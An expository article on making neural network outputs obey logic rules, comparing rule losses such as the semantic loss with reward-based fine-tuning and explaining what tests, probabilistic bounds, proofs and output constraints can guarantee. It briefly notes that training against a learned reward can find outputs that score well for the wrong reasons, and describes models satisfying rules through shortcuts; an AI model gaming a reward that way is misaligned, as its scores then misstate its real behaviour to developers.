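# Logic rules in the training loss versus reward-based fine-tuning: what each can guarantee about a model's outputs

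## Rules, losses, rewards and four kinds of guarantee

Many machine-learning models produce outputs that should obey a rule. A program that recommends medicines must never recommend two drugs that are dangerous together, and a classifier that labels a photograph "dog" should also label it "animal". *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) discusses cases of both kinds and notes that a single violation invalidates the whole prediction, however accurate the model is on average. Standard neural networks do not guarantee that a given prediction will obey the rule.

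A rule here is a condition on a model's outputs, or on its inputs and outputs together, that a program can evaluate as true or false. Developers can try to train a model to obey a rule in two main ways. They can add a term to the training loss that shrinks as the outputs come closer to obeying the rule, or they can let the model produce outputs and then reward the ones that obey the rule or that people prefer.

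A small example is enough to compare the two methods. A model reads documents and attaches up to two tags, P for "contains personal data" and Q for "publish". The rule is "if P then not Q". Of the four possible combinations of tags, only P together with Q breaks it.

### From probabilities to tags

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. For each document, the tagging model computes p, the probability it gives to tag P, and q, the probability it gives to tag Q. A program can turn these probabilities into tags by thresholding or sampling. Thresholding is usual in classification, and the default is to answer "yes" whenever the probability exceeds 0.5, according to *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a documentation page for the widely used software library scikit-learn. Sampling draws each tag at random, so that a tag with probability 0.4 appears four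 times in ten on average. Language models usually use sampling. They give a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

Whether the outputs obey the rule can depend on whether the program thresholds the probabilities or samples from them. Suppose p and q are both 0.4. Thresholding attaches neither tag, so the rule holds, but sampling the tags independently attaches both with probability 0.16, which breaks the rule. If p and q are both 0.6, thresholding breaks the rule every time and sampling breaks it 36% of the time. A claim that the model obeys the rule therefore needs to specify how probabilities become outputs.

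Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the training data. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step calculates how a slight increase in each parameter would change the loss, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces it.

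This procedure needs a loss that changes smoothly. A true-or-false rule doesn't provide one, because a tiny change in q usually doesn't change the result, which leaves no slope to follow. The two routes get around this in different ways.

### The rule loss and the reward

The first route replaces the true-or-false verdict with a smooth stand-in, the rule loss, and adds it to the ordinary loss:

total loss = task loss + weight × rule loss

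For the tagging model, a simple rule loss is the product p × q, which is close to 1 when the model is confident of both tags and close to 0 when it is confident that at least one is absent. More principled choices include the semantic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a sampled output obeys the rule. Quite different systems use the same additive form. *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* (Upreti and Belle, 2026) describes a generator of synthetic data whose objective adds a weight times (1 − s), where s is a truth score between 0 and 1. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) also adds a weighted logical loss, but evaluates it at the worst point that a search can find in a small neighbourhood of each training input, so training also includes inputs near the data.

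Reward-based fine-tuning, the second route, can use the rule as it is, because the score does not have to be differentiable. The model samples an output, a program or another model scores it, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) distinguishes two sources for the score. The first is a deterministic program that checks the output, for instance by returning 1 for a permitted pair of tags and 0 for a forbidden one. This is called a verifiable reward, and it always gives the same output the same score. The second is a separate model, trained on human preferences or labels, that estimates how good the output is. Because the estimate is approximate, training can find outputs that score well for the wrong reasons. Learned scores are still the usual choice where no program can check correctness, and much of preference fine-tuning,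 which starts from judgments of which of two outputs is better, relies on them.

Reward-based fine-tuning also usually optimises a weighted sum. In the standard objective that Lambert gives, training maximises the average reward minus a weight times the distance between the model's output probabilities and those of the model it started from. A larger weight keeps the model closer to its starting point, which limits how far it can change to increase the reward.

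### Why a weighted penalty is a trade-off

Gradient descent lowers the sum of the task loss and the weighted rule loss, so a decrease in one can offset an increase in the other. If breaking the rule on some documents lowers the task loss by more than it raises the weighted rule loss, the minimum lies at parameters that break the rule.

The tagging model shows this in a few lines of arithmetic. Take a group of documents that look alike to the model. All of them contain personal data, and the model is certain of it, so p stays at 1. The people who labelled the training data marked nine in ten of these documents for publication anyway. With no rule loss, cross-entropy is lowest at q = 0.9. Adding the rule loss p × q with weight w moves the minimum to the value of q that solves

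0.9/q = 0.1/(1 − q) + w

With w = 1, q is about 0.68, and thresholding still publishes every document in the group. Thresholding drops the tag only when w exceeds 1.6. With w = 2, q is about 0.41, so the thresholded output satisfies the rule, but sampling would still publish about 41% of the documents. No finite weight brings q to zero, because the cross-entropy on the documents marked "publish" grows without limit as q approaches zero.

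The values 1.6 and 2 apply only to this group of documents, which is itself a practical problem. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed weight sets the rate at which training trades task performance against the requirement, but not how fully the model meets the requirement. They trained a classifier under the requirement that its average predicted probability for one class be at least 70%, and tried 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest weights reached at most 54% and the six largest overshot to 75% or more, so none hit the target. A method that raises the weight while the requirement is unmet, and lowers it when the requirement is more than met, hit the target for 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried. Its accuracy at the target was 84%, against 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. They concede that a finer search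 might well have found a fixed weight that worked.

Sometimes no penalty weight gives the right answer. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, with sin x limited to at most some level between 0 and 1. The best permitted x is the one at which sin x equals that level. But minimising cos x + w sin x gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, for every weight w below 1, and x = 0, which satisfies the limit but makes cos x as large as possible, for every weight above 1. No weight produces the best permitted x, which lies between the two. Neural network losses are also non-convex in their parameters, so a developer cannot rule out the same problem when training a network.

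Ramirez and colleagues direct this criticism at terms that penalize the constrained quantity at every value. They exempt classical penalty methods, which penalize only the amount by which an output exceeds the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) applies a penalty of this second type on the reward side. It multiplies the amount by which expected cost exceeds a threshold by a fixed weight, and the penalty is zero below the threshold. The paper presents the fixed weight as an advantage because enforcement never weakens while the constraint is violated. However, the penalty applies to expected cost, which is an average over many prompts and outputs.

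An average does not show how often a model's outputs are unacceptable. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) illustrates this with a two-valued example: 5% of cases have a degradation of 1.1, where anything above 1 is unacceptable, and the rest have none. The average is only 0.055, yet one case in twenty is unacceptable. The paper instead limits the share of training examples that exceed the threshold. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) gives each example its own adjustable weight. In its experiments the worst violations shrink, although some remain. Such methods express the requirement more faithfully than a fixed weight does, but they do not settle whether the trained model will meet it on documents outside the training set. Ramirez and colleagues list this among the objections to their own position.

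### Four things a developer might claim

After training, the developer may want to assure someone else that the model obeys the rule. This assurance can take four forms, each needing its own evidence.

**The rule held on the inputs tested.** The evidence is a record of the input documents, the output tags and the checking program's verdicts. The claim covers only those documents, so only an error in the record can refute it. If the test covered a thousand documents, a violation on the 1,001st would not contradict the claim. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes that a test verifies one specific input and not the rest of the admissible set. If the model samples its outputs, the claim covers only the outputs drawn during the test, because the same document may receive different tags on another run.

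**The violation rate is below a bound, with stated confidence.** The violation rate is the share of outputs that break the rule over a stated distribution of inputs, such as the documents an office receives in a year. The evidence is a random sample from that distribution that the developer has not used for training or tuning. If the true rate were 0.1% or more, the chance of no violations in 3,000 independent documents would be at most 0.999 to the power 3,000, or just under 5%. A sample of that size with no violations therefore supports "below 0.1%, with 95% confidence". For some networks, a program can instead compute a guaranteed range for the probability of obeying the rule, given a mathematical description of the input distribution. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method.

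One violation does not refute a claim of this kind, but a second, larger sample with a violation rate clearly above the bound would be strong evidence against it. More often, the claim stops applying because the office begins to receive different documents. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) lists this dependence on the input distribution as a weakness of probabilistic guarantees, along with their tendency to miss rare events. A rate just below 0.1% would still mean almost a thousand violations in a million documents.

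**The rule holds for every input in a region.** This takes a mathematical proof, which a program constructs from the trained network's parameters in a process called formal verification. A single counterexample inside the region would refute the claim and expose a fault in the proof or in the program that made it. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine in the VERAPAK Neural Network Verifier* (2026) describes verifiers as complex software, susceptible to bugs that can produce mathematically invalid guarantees.

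A model can do much better on tests of a rule than on attempts to prove it. Flinkow and colleagues trained image classifiers with DL2, an early method for turning logical formulas into losses, under a rule that keeps clothing and footwear apart. A deliberate search for violations near each test image found none for 99.8% of the images. On a random subset, a verifier proved the rule for only 31% of the neighbourhoods, ran out of time on about 37%, and disproved the rule for the rest.

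Proofs are also limited, because each one covers only the inputs in a given region, typically a small neighbourhood of one input. A proof supports a claim about the violation rate only if we know what share of real inputs fall inside that region. A verifier cannot readily take "every document that mentions a living person" as a region because, as the NSF workshop report observes, properties of meaning typically have no analytical form.

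**No output can break the rule.** A guarantee by construction rests on an argument about how the system produces outputs. In the tagging example, a final step could delete Q whenever P is present. In Konathala and colleagues' general definition, a model complies with a set of constraints if its top-ranked values satisfy all of them for every possible input. They ensure this with a final layer that adjusts the network's probabilities so that the top-ranked values satisfy the constraints. A critic could refute such a guarantee only by finding an error in the argument or the code, or a way for outputs to bypass the final step.

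Even this strongest claim covers only the rule. If the model overlooks a name in a document, P is absent and Q is allowed, so the personal data is released even though the rule holds. Upreti and Belle found a related problem in synthetic taxi records, where a generator can place every drop-off after its pick-up and still produce trip durations unlike those of real trips.

A low rule loss after training would be evidence that the model satisfies the rule if the loss were sound, meaning that a low value guarantees satisfaction. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* that the known theorem for DL2 links satisfaction to a loss of exactly zero, which training does not reach in practice. Flinkow and colleagues' loss led to much higher rates of proof in several experiments, but they do not prove that a loss below a given value implies the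 rule. Rewards logged during fine-tuning are no more conclusive, since they score outputs from earlier versions of the model on the training prompts. One of the two routes may, under some conditions, establish one of the four claims by itself. Otherwise, training only makes the claim more likely to be true, and a separate test, proof or change to the output mechanism has to establish it.

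## Stating the rule so that a program can check it

Any claim that a model obeys a rule depends on how someone wrote the rule. Usually the rule starts as a sentence, such as "don't publish documents that contain personal data". To turn it into a condition a program can check, a developer chooses variables, decides how to read each one from the model's output, writes a formula over them, and checks which combinations of values the formula allows.

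### From a sentence to a formula

The tagging model already has the two variables the sentence needs, the tags P and Q, and thresholding makes each one true or false. If a language model gave its decision in prose instead, the developer would need a program to turn the prose into values of P and Q, and a policy for answers like "publish after removing the names". Both would then be part of the rule.

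The formula is "if P then not Q". In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so this one means the same as "not P or not Q". A choice of true or false for every variable is called an assignment. Two variables have four assignments, and the rule allows three of them:

| P: personal data | Q: publish | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | holds |
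| no | yes | holds |
| yes | no | holds |
| yes | yes | broken |

The table also shows that the rule holds whenever P is absent, so a model that never attaches P satisfies it on every document. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026), which studies systems that combine neural networks with logical rules, calls this a constraint satisfaction shortcut, in which the model satisfies the constraint trivially without learning the concept behind it. The problem is worst when few examples have labels and most of the training signal comes from the rule.

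Each extra variable doubles the number of assignments, and 41 variables have about 2.2 trillion. Programs therefore store large rules in conjunctive normal form, a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause joins variables or negated variables with "or". For example, "not P or not Q" is one clause. In DIMACS, the usual text format for logic solvers, it is written "-1 -2 0", where 1 and 2 stand for P and Q, the minus signs mean "not", and the zero ends the clause. A program can quickly check one output against thousands of clauses, even when they allow too many assignments to list.

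### Rules about inputs and sequences

To check "if P then not Q", a program needs only the tags. Other rules relate the output to the input. One for the tagging model is "if the document contains a string in the format of a passport number, then P", which is simple to check because a program can search the document for the string.

Robustness rules also relate inputs to outputs. They require that a small change to the input leave the output unchanged. For an image x and a small number ε, a typical robustness rule is:

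for every image x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε, label(x′) = label(x)

A program can test one altered image by running the model on both the original and the altered version, but a claim about the whole region needs a proof. With text, the developer also has to decide which changes count as small. Adding one name to a document should change P, so a rule that no one-word edit may change P would be wrong.

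Rules on sequences, such as "after printing a patient's record number, never print a home address", concern the order in which things appear. A program can check this rule by reading the text from left to right and recording whether a record number has appeared. Later text can't undo a violation, so the program can report one immediately. If the rule is instead that every opened bracket must be closed, a text may be incomplete halfway through and correct by the end, so the program often has to wait for the last token.

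### Wishes that resist formalisation

"Be helpful" and "do no harm" are hard to formalise because a program cannot read the relevant variables from the output. Whether an answer helped depends on who asked and what they did with it, and careful people can disagree about the same answer. A developer could still define a variable H for "helpful", have a classifier set it, and adopt the rule "H". A program can check that formula, but deciding when H is true is as hard as the original problem.

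The alternative is a proxy that a program can check. "Do no harm" might become "never recommend a dose above the listed maximum". A program can check doses against this rule, but the rule ignores every other harm and may block a specialist's justified exception. "If P then not Q" is itself a proxy for respecting people's privacy. It blocks a staff directory even if everyone listed agreed to publication. If data labellers count only names and addresses as "personal data", it also allows an anonymous case history whose subject a neighbour would recognise. Where no proxy is good enough, developers often train on human judgments instead.

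### What the tags refer to

The formula constrains only the tags, so a model that overlooks personal data can obey the rule while the office publishes that data.

How to connect a symbol to the thing it should stand for is called the symbol grounding problem, a term from a 1990 paper by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, review how trained models get this connection wrong. Naming a variable "pedestrian" doesn't make a model use it for pedestrians, though developers expect it to. In the paper's example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A model that labels pedestrians as red lights still stops every time, so its driving decisions during training look perfect. Suppose a new rule then lets the car proceed in an emergency if there is no pedestrian. In an emergency with a person in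 front of the car, the same model would report a red light and no pedestrian, and the car would drive on.

This kind of error can occur when training checks the final decision but not the intermediate concepts. Marconato and colleagues also give a toy training set of two sums of handwritten digits, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right. More examples would rule out this misreading, but in the driving task no number of correct stop decisions would distinguish pedestrians from red lights, because the rule treats them identically.

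*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such confusions to symmetries in the constraints. "If P then not Q" is symmetric because it means "not both P and Q", so swapping P and Q doesn't change its meaning. Suppose a model tags exactly the documents with personal data as "publish", and exactly the documents that are fit for release as "contains personal data". No document gets both tags, so the model always satisfies the rule, even though the office publishes every document it meant to protect.

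The tagging model is unlikely to swap the two tags completely, because it trains on documents that people have labelled with both tags, and a complete swap would make the task loss very high. With these labels, the remaining problem is ordinary classification mistakes, which the developer can measure by comparing the model's tags with fresh human labels. A proof of the rule would not reveal those mistakes. Marconato and colleagues make the same point about driving, where verifying that a car always stops when its "pedestrian" variable is true gives little assurance if that variable does not track pedestrians.

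### Permissive, strict and incomparable formulas

Even if every tag is correct, the formula may not express what the developer meant. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, studied this type of error by asking language models to translate written descriptions into formulas, then comparing each result with a reference formula. They used model counting, which means counting the assignments that satisfy a formula. (In logic, a satisfying assignment is called a "model". The word has nothing to do with neural networks here.)

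Several scores compare the generated formula with the reference. Precision is the share of assignments allowed by the generated formula that the reference also allows. Recall is the share of assignments allowed by the reference that the generated formula also allows. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and equals 1 only if the two formulas allow the same assignments. The model-count ratio is the number of assignments the generated formula allows divided by the number the reference allows.

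A formula is permissive if it allows everything the reference allows and something more, and strict if it allows only part of what the reference allows. It is incomparable if it wrongly allows some assignments and wrongly forbids others. The running example has room for all three errors:

| Formula written | Assignments allowed | Type | Precision | Recall | F1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
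| if P then not Q | neither, P only, Q only | equal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| no restriction | all four | permissive | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| exactly one of P and Q | P only, Q only | strict | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| if Q then P | neither, P only, both | incomparable | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The permissive error could happen if the writer read the sentence as a description of what the office already does and left it out of the formula. The model could then publish personal data without breaking any rule. The strict error comes from reading the sentence as "publish everything except personal data". The office would then have to publish every document without personal data, including drafts and internal memos.

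The scores do not reflect how much damage each error would do. The formula with no restriction has a higher F1 than the strict one, although only the strict one prevents the leak. The reversed formula, "if Q then P", has a perfect ratio of 1.00 because its two mistakes cancel out. Bortolotti and colleagues stress recall, since a system that enforces a formula can never produce an output that the formula wrongly excludes, but precision matters at least as much for a rule meant to prevent leaks.

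### How well language models write the formulas

Bortolotti and colleagues' benchmark, auto-nesy-bench, has 18 tasks, including adding digits, checking small sudoku grids and choosing driving actions. The reference formulas have between 9 and 102 variables and up to 129,648 clauses. The researchers counted assignments exactly for tasks with at most 20 variables and used an approximate counter for larger ones. They tested eleven language models, each with all ten combinations of two prompting styles and five output formats. Missing or unparseable formulas scored zero.

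With detailed task descriptions, the scores were:

| Language model | F1, average of ten set-ups | F1, best set-up |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.786 | 0.984 |
| gemma4-31b | 0.706 | 0.991 |
| qwen3-32b | 0.655 | 0.935 |
| olmo3-32b-think | 0.569 | 0.733 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.505 | 0.769 |
| qwen3-coder-next | 0.478 | 0.755 |
| phi4-reasoning-plus | 0.423 | 0.721 |
| deepseek-r1-llama-70b | 0.412 | 0.676 |
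| qwen3-8b | 0.372 | 0.649 |
| mistral-nemo | 0.053 | 0.259 |
| gemma3-27b | 0.040 | 0.135 |

The best-set-up scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each set-up using the same 18 tasks they scored it on. Still, the output format clearly matters. The models averaged 0.575 when they wrote Python code for CPMpy, a constraint-modelling library, and 0.364 when they wrote DIMACS clauses directly. All eleven models have open weights and at most 117 billion parameters, so the results do not show what the strongest commercial models can do.

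For each task, two of the researchers wrote a detailed description in the role of an expert and a short one in the role of a non-expert who knows the task. Averaged over all models and set-ups, F1 was 0.455 with the detailed descriptions and 0.330 with the short ones. The difference is clearer for gpt-oss-120b when it wrote CPMpy code after step-by-step reasoning. Its formula matched the reference exactly on 16 of the 18 tasks with detailed descriptions and on nine with short ones, though the comparison for one other task with a short description did not finish.

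The driving task shows how the short descriptions lead models to omit variables. In the detailed version, a car may move forward if it has a green light, a vehicle ahead that it can follow, or a clear road, provided that nothing on a second list blocks the way. The short version requires only that the car be "allowed to proceed" and the road ahead be clear. Given the short version, gpt-oss-120b left five of the 25 variables out of its formula, including the one for following a vehicle, and two smaller models each left out six. In a task on multiplying digits, qwen3-8b omitted 45 variables for products that no two digits can give, such as 11 and 13. Its formula should have set those variables to false, but instead allowed them to be true.

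Detailed descriptions did not remove every error. For a task about paths across a small grid, gpt-oss-120b wrote a formula that was too permissive, allowing 1.75 times as many assignments as the reference. Its formula for tagging road users allowed some invalid assignments and excluded some valid ones. In a task that compares shapes and colours in two images, qwen3-8b wrote a formula so strict that it allowed only 2% of the valid assignments. Across models and benchmarks, recall was generally higher than precision, which Bortolotti and colleagues take as a sign that the formulas tend to be permissive. Permissive errors are more dangerous than strict ones when a rule is meant to prevent leaks. Errors in the formulas also affect predictors trained with them, though often less than the formula scores suggest.

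The benchmark gave the language models the name and meaning of every variable, so it tested only whether they could write the formula. A developer starting from a policy document also has to choose the variables, and has no reference formula to compare against. For a short rule, the developer can list every assignment and read through them. For a longer one, the developer can use a logic solver to search for an allowed assignment that they think the rule should forbid, such as one with both P and Q. If the solver finds one, the formula is too permissive. To test whether the formula is too strict, the developer can collect clearly acceptable outputs and check that it allows them all. The solver search and the strictness test can find only the mistakes that the developer thought to look for.

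## Semantic loss: training on the probability that the rule holds

The product p × q works as a rule loss for "if P then not Q" only because a single assignment, P and Q both true, breaks that rule. The semantic loss works for any formula over yes-or-no variables. It is the negative logarithm of the satisfaction probability, the chance that an output sampled from the model obeys the rule.

### Adding up the allowed assignments

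Suppose the model gives a document p = 0.6 and q = 0.9, and a program then draws each tag independently. The probability of an assignment is the product of each tag's probability if it is present, or one minus that probability if it is absent.

| Assignment | Probability | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| neither tag | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | holds |
| Q only | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | holds |
| P only | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | holds |
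| both tags | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | broken |

The three allowed assignments add up to 0.46, so the loss is −ln 0.46, or about 0.777. Since the only forbidden assignment has probability pq, the loss for this rule is simply −ln(1 − pq). The general formula is:

semantic loss = −ln (sum over allowed assignments of the product of their factors)

When pq is small, the semantic loss, −ln(1 − pq), is almost equal to pq. As the model becomes nearly certain of both tags, pq approaches 1 while the semantic loss grows without limit, so the semantic loss penalizes confident violations far more than pq does.

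Some rules are easy to satisfy by chance, so a satisfaction probability needs a baseline. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) uses the probability of satisfying the rule when every variable has a 0.5 probability of being true. Three of the four assignments satisfy the tagging rule, so its baseline is 0.75. The model's satisfaction probability is 0.46, so it obeys the rule less often than random assignment would.

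The loss does not specify which tag to remove. A network computes each probability from an unbounded score. At p = 0.6 and q = 0.9, the first small step of gradient descent lowers the score for P four times as much as the score for Q, because the model is less sure of P. If the two scores were free parameters and this were the only training loss, p would be about 0.007 and q about 0.76 when the violation probability fell to 0.5%. After thresholding, the document would be published without a "personal data" tag. Only the task loss, through the human labels, pushes p back up.

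Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced the loss in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* and derived it from axioms. One axiom requires that a stricter rule never have a lower loss than a looser one. It follows that two formulas with the same meaning have the same loss, so "if P then not Q" and "not P or not Q" train the model identically. Another axiom requires that the loss for the rule "P" on its own equal the ordinary cross-entropy for the label P. Xu and colleagues proved that only the semantic loss satisfies all their axioms, up to a constant factor.

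### What a low semantic loss proves

Because the loss is a logarithm of a probability, it is easy to turn back into one:

violation probability = 1 − exp(−loss)

A loss of 0.777 corresponds to a violation probability of 0.54, as in the table. This is the exact probability that an output sampled for that one document breaks the rule. A checking program could estimate it by sampling many outputs and counting the violations. The same probability also links the loss to the average reward in reward-based fine-tuning.

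A developer usually sees only the average loss over many documents. The curve 1 − exp(−loss) bends downwards, and for such curves Jensen's inequality says that the average of the curve's values is at most the curve's value at the average. So:

mean violation probability ≤ 1 − exp(−mean loss)

If the mean loss on a set of documents is 0.01, the mean violation probability on that set is at most 0.00995. Running the model once on each of 10,000 such documents would produce fewer than 100 violations on average. This bound follows directly from the loss, without a separate test for violations.

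The guarantee holds only under three conditions. The developer must compute the loss with the final parameters, since a running average from training includes earlier versions of the model. The loss must use the natural log and be taken before any weight is applied. The deployed system must also sample each tag independently, as the formula assumes. If it instead chooses tags by applying a threshold to their probabilities, a document with a low loss can still break the rule every time.

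The bound also covers only the average over the set. Suppose 99 documents have a loss of zero and one has a loss of 1. The mean loss is 0.01, but the last document has a violation probability of 63%. A developer who has the individual losses can convert each one to a violation probability, find the worst, and average them to get the exact mean (0.63% here). The Jensen bound is useful when only the mean loss is available.

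When each rule has its own semantic loss, the developer gets a separate bound for each rule. The probability that an output breaks at least one rule is at most the sum of the separate violation probabilities, so ten rules with bounds of 0.00995 each give a joint bound of just under 10%. Joining the rules into one formula with "and" gives the exact probability that they all hold, but that formula may be much harder to handle.

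### Circuits that avoid listing every assignment

Summing the probabilities of the allowed assignments is a standard problem called weighted model counting. It is #P-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose individual solutions are quick to check. Computer scientists do not expect a fast method that works for every formula.

Many practical rules have enough structure to avoid the full list. A compiler rewrites the formula as a circuit, a diagram of "and" and "or" gates, and the training program then replaces each "and" with multiplication and each "or" with addition. For the tagging rule, the circuit with p = 0.6 and q = 0.9 is:

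```
OR  (+)                    0.40 + 0.06 = 0.46
|-- AND (x)                0.4 x 1.0  = 0.40
|   |-- not P              0.4
|   `-- OR (+)             0.9 + 0.1  = 1.0
|       |-- Q              0.9
|       `-- not Q          0.1
`-- AND (x)                0.6 x 0.1  = 0.06
    |-- P                  0.6
    `-- not Q              0.1
```

The same replacement would fail on the original formula. "Not P or not Q" would become 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, which double-counts the assignment with neither tag. The compiled circuit avoids this because the branches of each "or" can never be true together, a property called determinism. The inputs of each "and" must also share no variables, a property called decomposability. Without decomposability, "P and P" would become 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 instead of 0.6. The branches of each "or" must also mention the same variables, so the circuit includes "Q or not Q" even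 though it is always true.

One pass up the circuit gives the satisfaction probability and one pass down gives the gradients, each in time proportional to the circuit's size. The circuit saves time by reusing partial results. The rule "exactly 20 of these 40 tags" allows about 138 billion assignments, but a circuit can process the tags in order and track only how many are present so far, which takes at most 840 running totals. The developer compiles the rule into a circuit once, before training. For some rules the circuit grows exponentially, and the developer then has to simplify the rule or approximate the probability.

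Xu and colleagues used circuits to train small networks on two rules that an output is unlikely to satisfy by chance. In one task, the network had to mark the edges of a shortest path between two given points on a 4-by-4 grid with some edges missing, and the rule was that the marked edges form a valid path between those points. In the other, it had to predict how a person would rank four types of sushi, given that person's ranking of six others, and the rule was that the output be a proper ranking.

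| Results on test examples | Paths, ordinary loss | Paths, with semantic loss | Rankings, ordinary loss | Rankings, with semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output obeys the rule | 6.99% | 69.89% | 2.72% | 55.28% |
| Whole output correct | 5.62% | 28.51% | 1.01% | 13.59% |
| Individual yes-or-no values correct | 85.91% | 83.14% | 75.78% | 72.43% |

With the ordinary loss, the path network got 86% of the individual edges right, but almost none of its outputs were valid paths. The semantic loss raised the share of valid paths tenfold and slightly lowered edge accuracy. About 30% of the predicted paths and 45% of the predicted rankings in the test still broke the rule.

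The effect is much smaller when the network can already learn the rule from the labels. In a digit-recognition task where exactly one of ten classes must be true, the loss raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4% when only 100 images had labels, because it pushed the network to choose one class confidently for each unlabelled image. When every image had a label, accuracy barely changed. Bortolotti and colleagues, who used the semantic loss with formulas written by language models, found the same pattern. When the formula matched the reference, the average F1 score rose by at most 0.02. The gains came mainly from the most tightly constrained tasks, such as sudoku, where the score rose by 0.11 to 0.15.

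### The independence assumption

Multiplying p by q assumes that the two tags are independent once the model has read the document. Suppose a document is either an internal memo that names people, which should get P only, or a public notice, which should get Q only, and the model can't distinguish the two. It should sensibly give each option a probability of one half. With independent tags, the closest match is p = q = 0.5, which gives a probability of one quarter to both tags together and one quarter to neither. The loss is then 0.288, and the model can reduce it to zero only by giving one particular tag a probability of zero.

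van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, criticise the assumption with a rule of exactly this form: a traffic light can't be red and green at once. They prove that an independent model reaches zero loss only if it is certain about some of the variables and those variables are enough to guarantee the rule. The loss therefore rewards confidence even where the data give no reason for it. They also show that the zero-loss solutions are often disconnected. If a network must read two handwritten digits from their sum alone, each pair of digits with the right sum is an isolated solution, and a network that has settled on one pair cannot move to another without raising the loss. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) describes independent outputs as standard practice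 and notes that the random starting parameters determine which solution gradient descent finds.

Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, instead attribute the overconfidence to training without negative examples, meaning pairs that break the rule. They represented each light by an image of a handwritten digit, 1 for on and 0 for off, and trained two independent networks on 3,200 pairs, labeled only by whether they obeyed the rule. When the training data included both pairs that obeyed the rule and pairs that broke it, the networks learned to read the digits almost perfectly. When the researchers removed the pairs that broke the rule, the networks read every pair as "both off", including pairs of 1s. They conclude that the 2024 critique applies to a truncated loss that leaves out negative examples.

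That remedy is not available for the tagging model, because the rule should hold for every document and no document has the label "rule broken". More relevant to this model, they also point out that the critique does not directly apply when the semantic loss is added to an ordinary loss on labelled data, since the labels then help decide between the options. For documents without labels, only the rule loss applies, so the problem remains.

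Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) reply in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* that the traffic-light test was too easy. Only one combination breaks that rule, so the label "broken" reveals both digits. In their harder task, each digit is 0 or 1 and the label shows only whether the two differ. A network that swaps 0 and 1 everywhere therefore gets every label right. All 20 training runs with independent outputs solved the labelling task, but 11 learned the swapped digits with high confidence. The paper proves that independent models can express doubt about this kind of swap only in rare cases.

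The researchers also tried networks that can represent dependence between the digits, either by giving each of the four combinations its own probability or by predicting one digit after the other. They trained some with the semantic loss and others with a "uniform" loss, which favors equal probability for every combination that fits the label. The calibration error below measures the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

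| Outputs and loss | Traffic lights: digits read correctly | Different digits: calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| independent, semantic | 99.9% | 55.0% |
| four combinations, semantic | 69.3% | 45.0% |
| four combinations, uniform | 75.7% | 6.6% |
| one after the other, semantic | 99.9% | 55.0% |
| one after the other, uniform | 88.8% | 10.2% |

No setup did best on both tasks. Allowing dependence barely improved calibration when the semantic loss was still used. The uniform loss improved calibration, but both networks trained with it classified fewer digits correctly in the easier task than the independent networks did.

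More recent work treats independence as one option among several. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) calls it a modelling choice and notes that logic-programming systems built on independent random choices can still express dependence by giving two variables a shared cause. Marconato and colleagues describe mixtures that spread probability over several consistent readings of the data. In *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) start with every variable hidden and reveal them over many steps. Predictions within a step are independent, so the usual circuits still work, but each step uses the values already revealed, which makes the variables in the final output dependent on one another.

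A guarantee depends on whether the deployed system samples in the way the loss assumes. Two systems could each attach tag P to half of all copies of a document and tag Q to half, with the first always attaching exactly one tag and the second attaching both or neither. A loss computed from p and q alone is 0.288 for both, yet the first system never breaks the rule and the second breaks it half the time. The Jensen bound fails for the second system because its tags are not independent.

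### Yes-or-no questions to a language model

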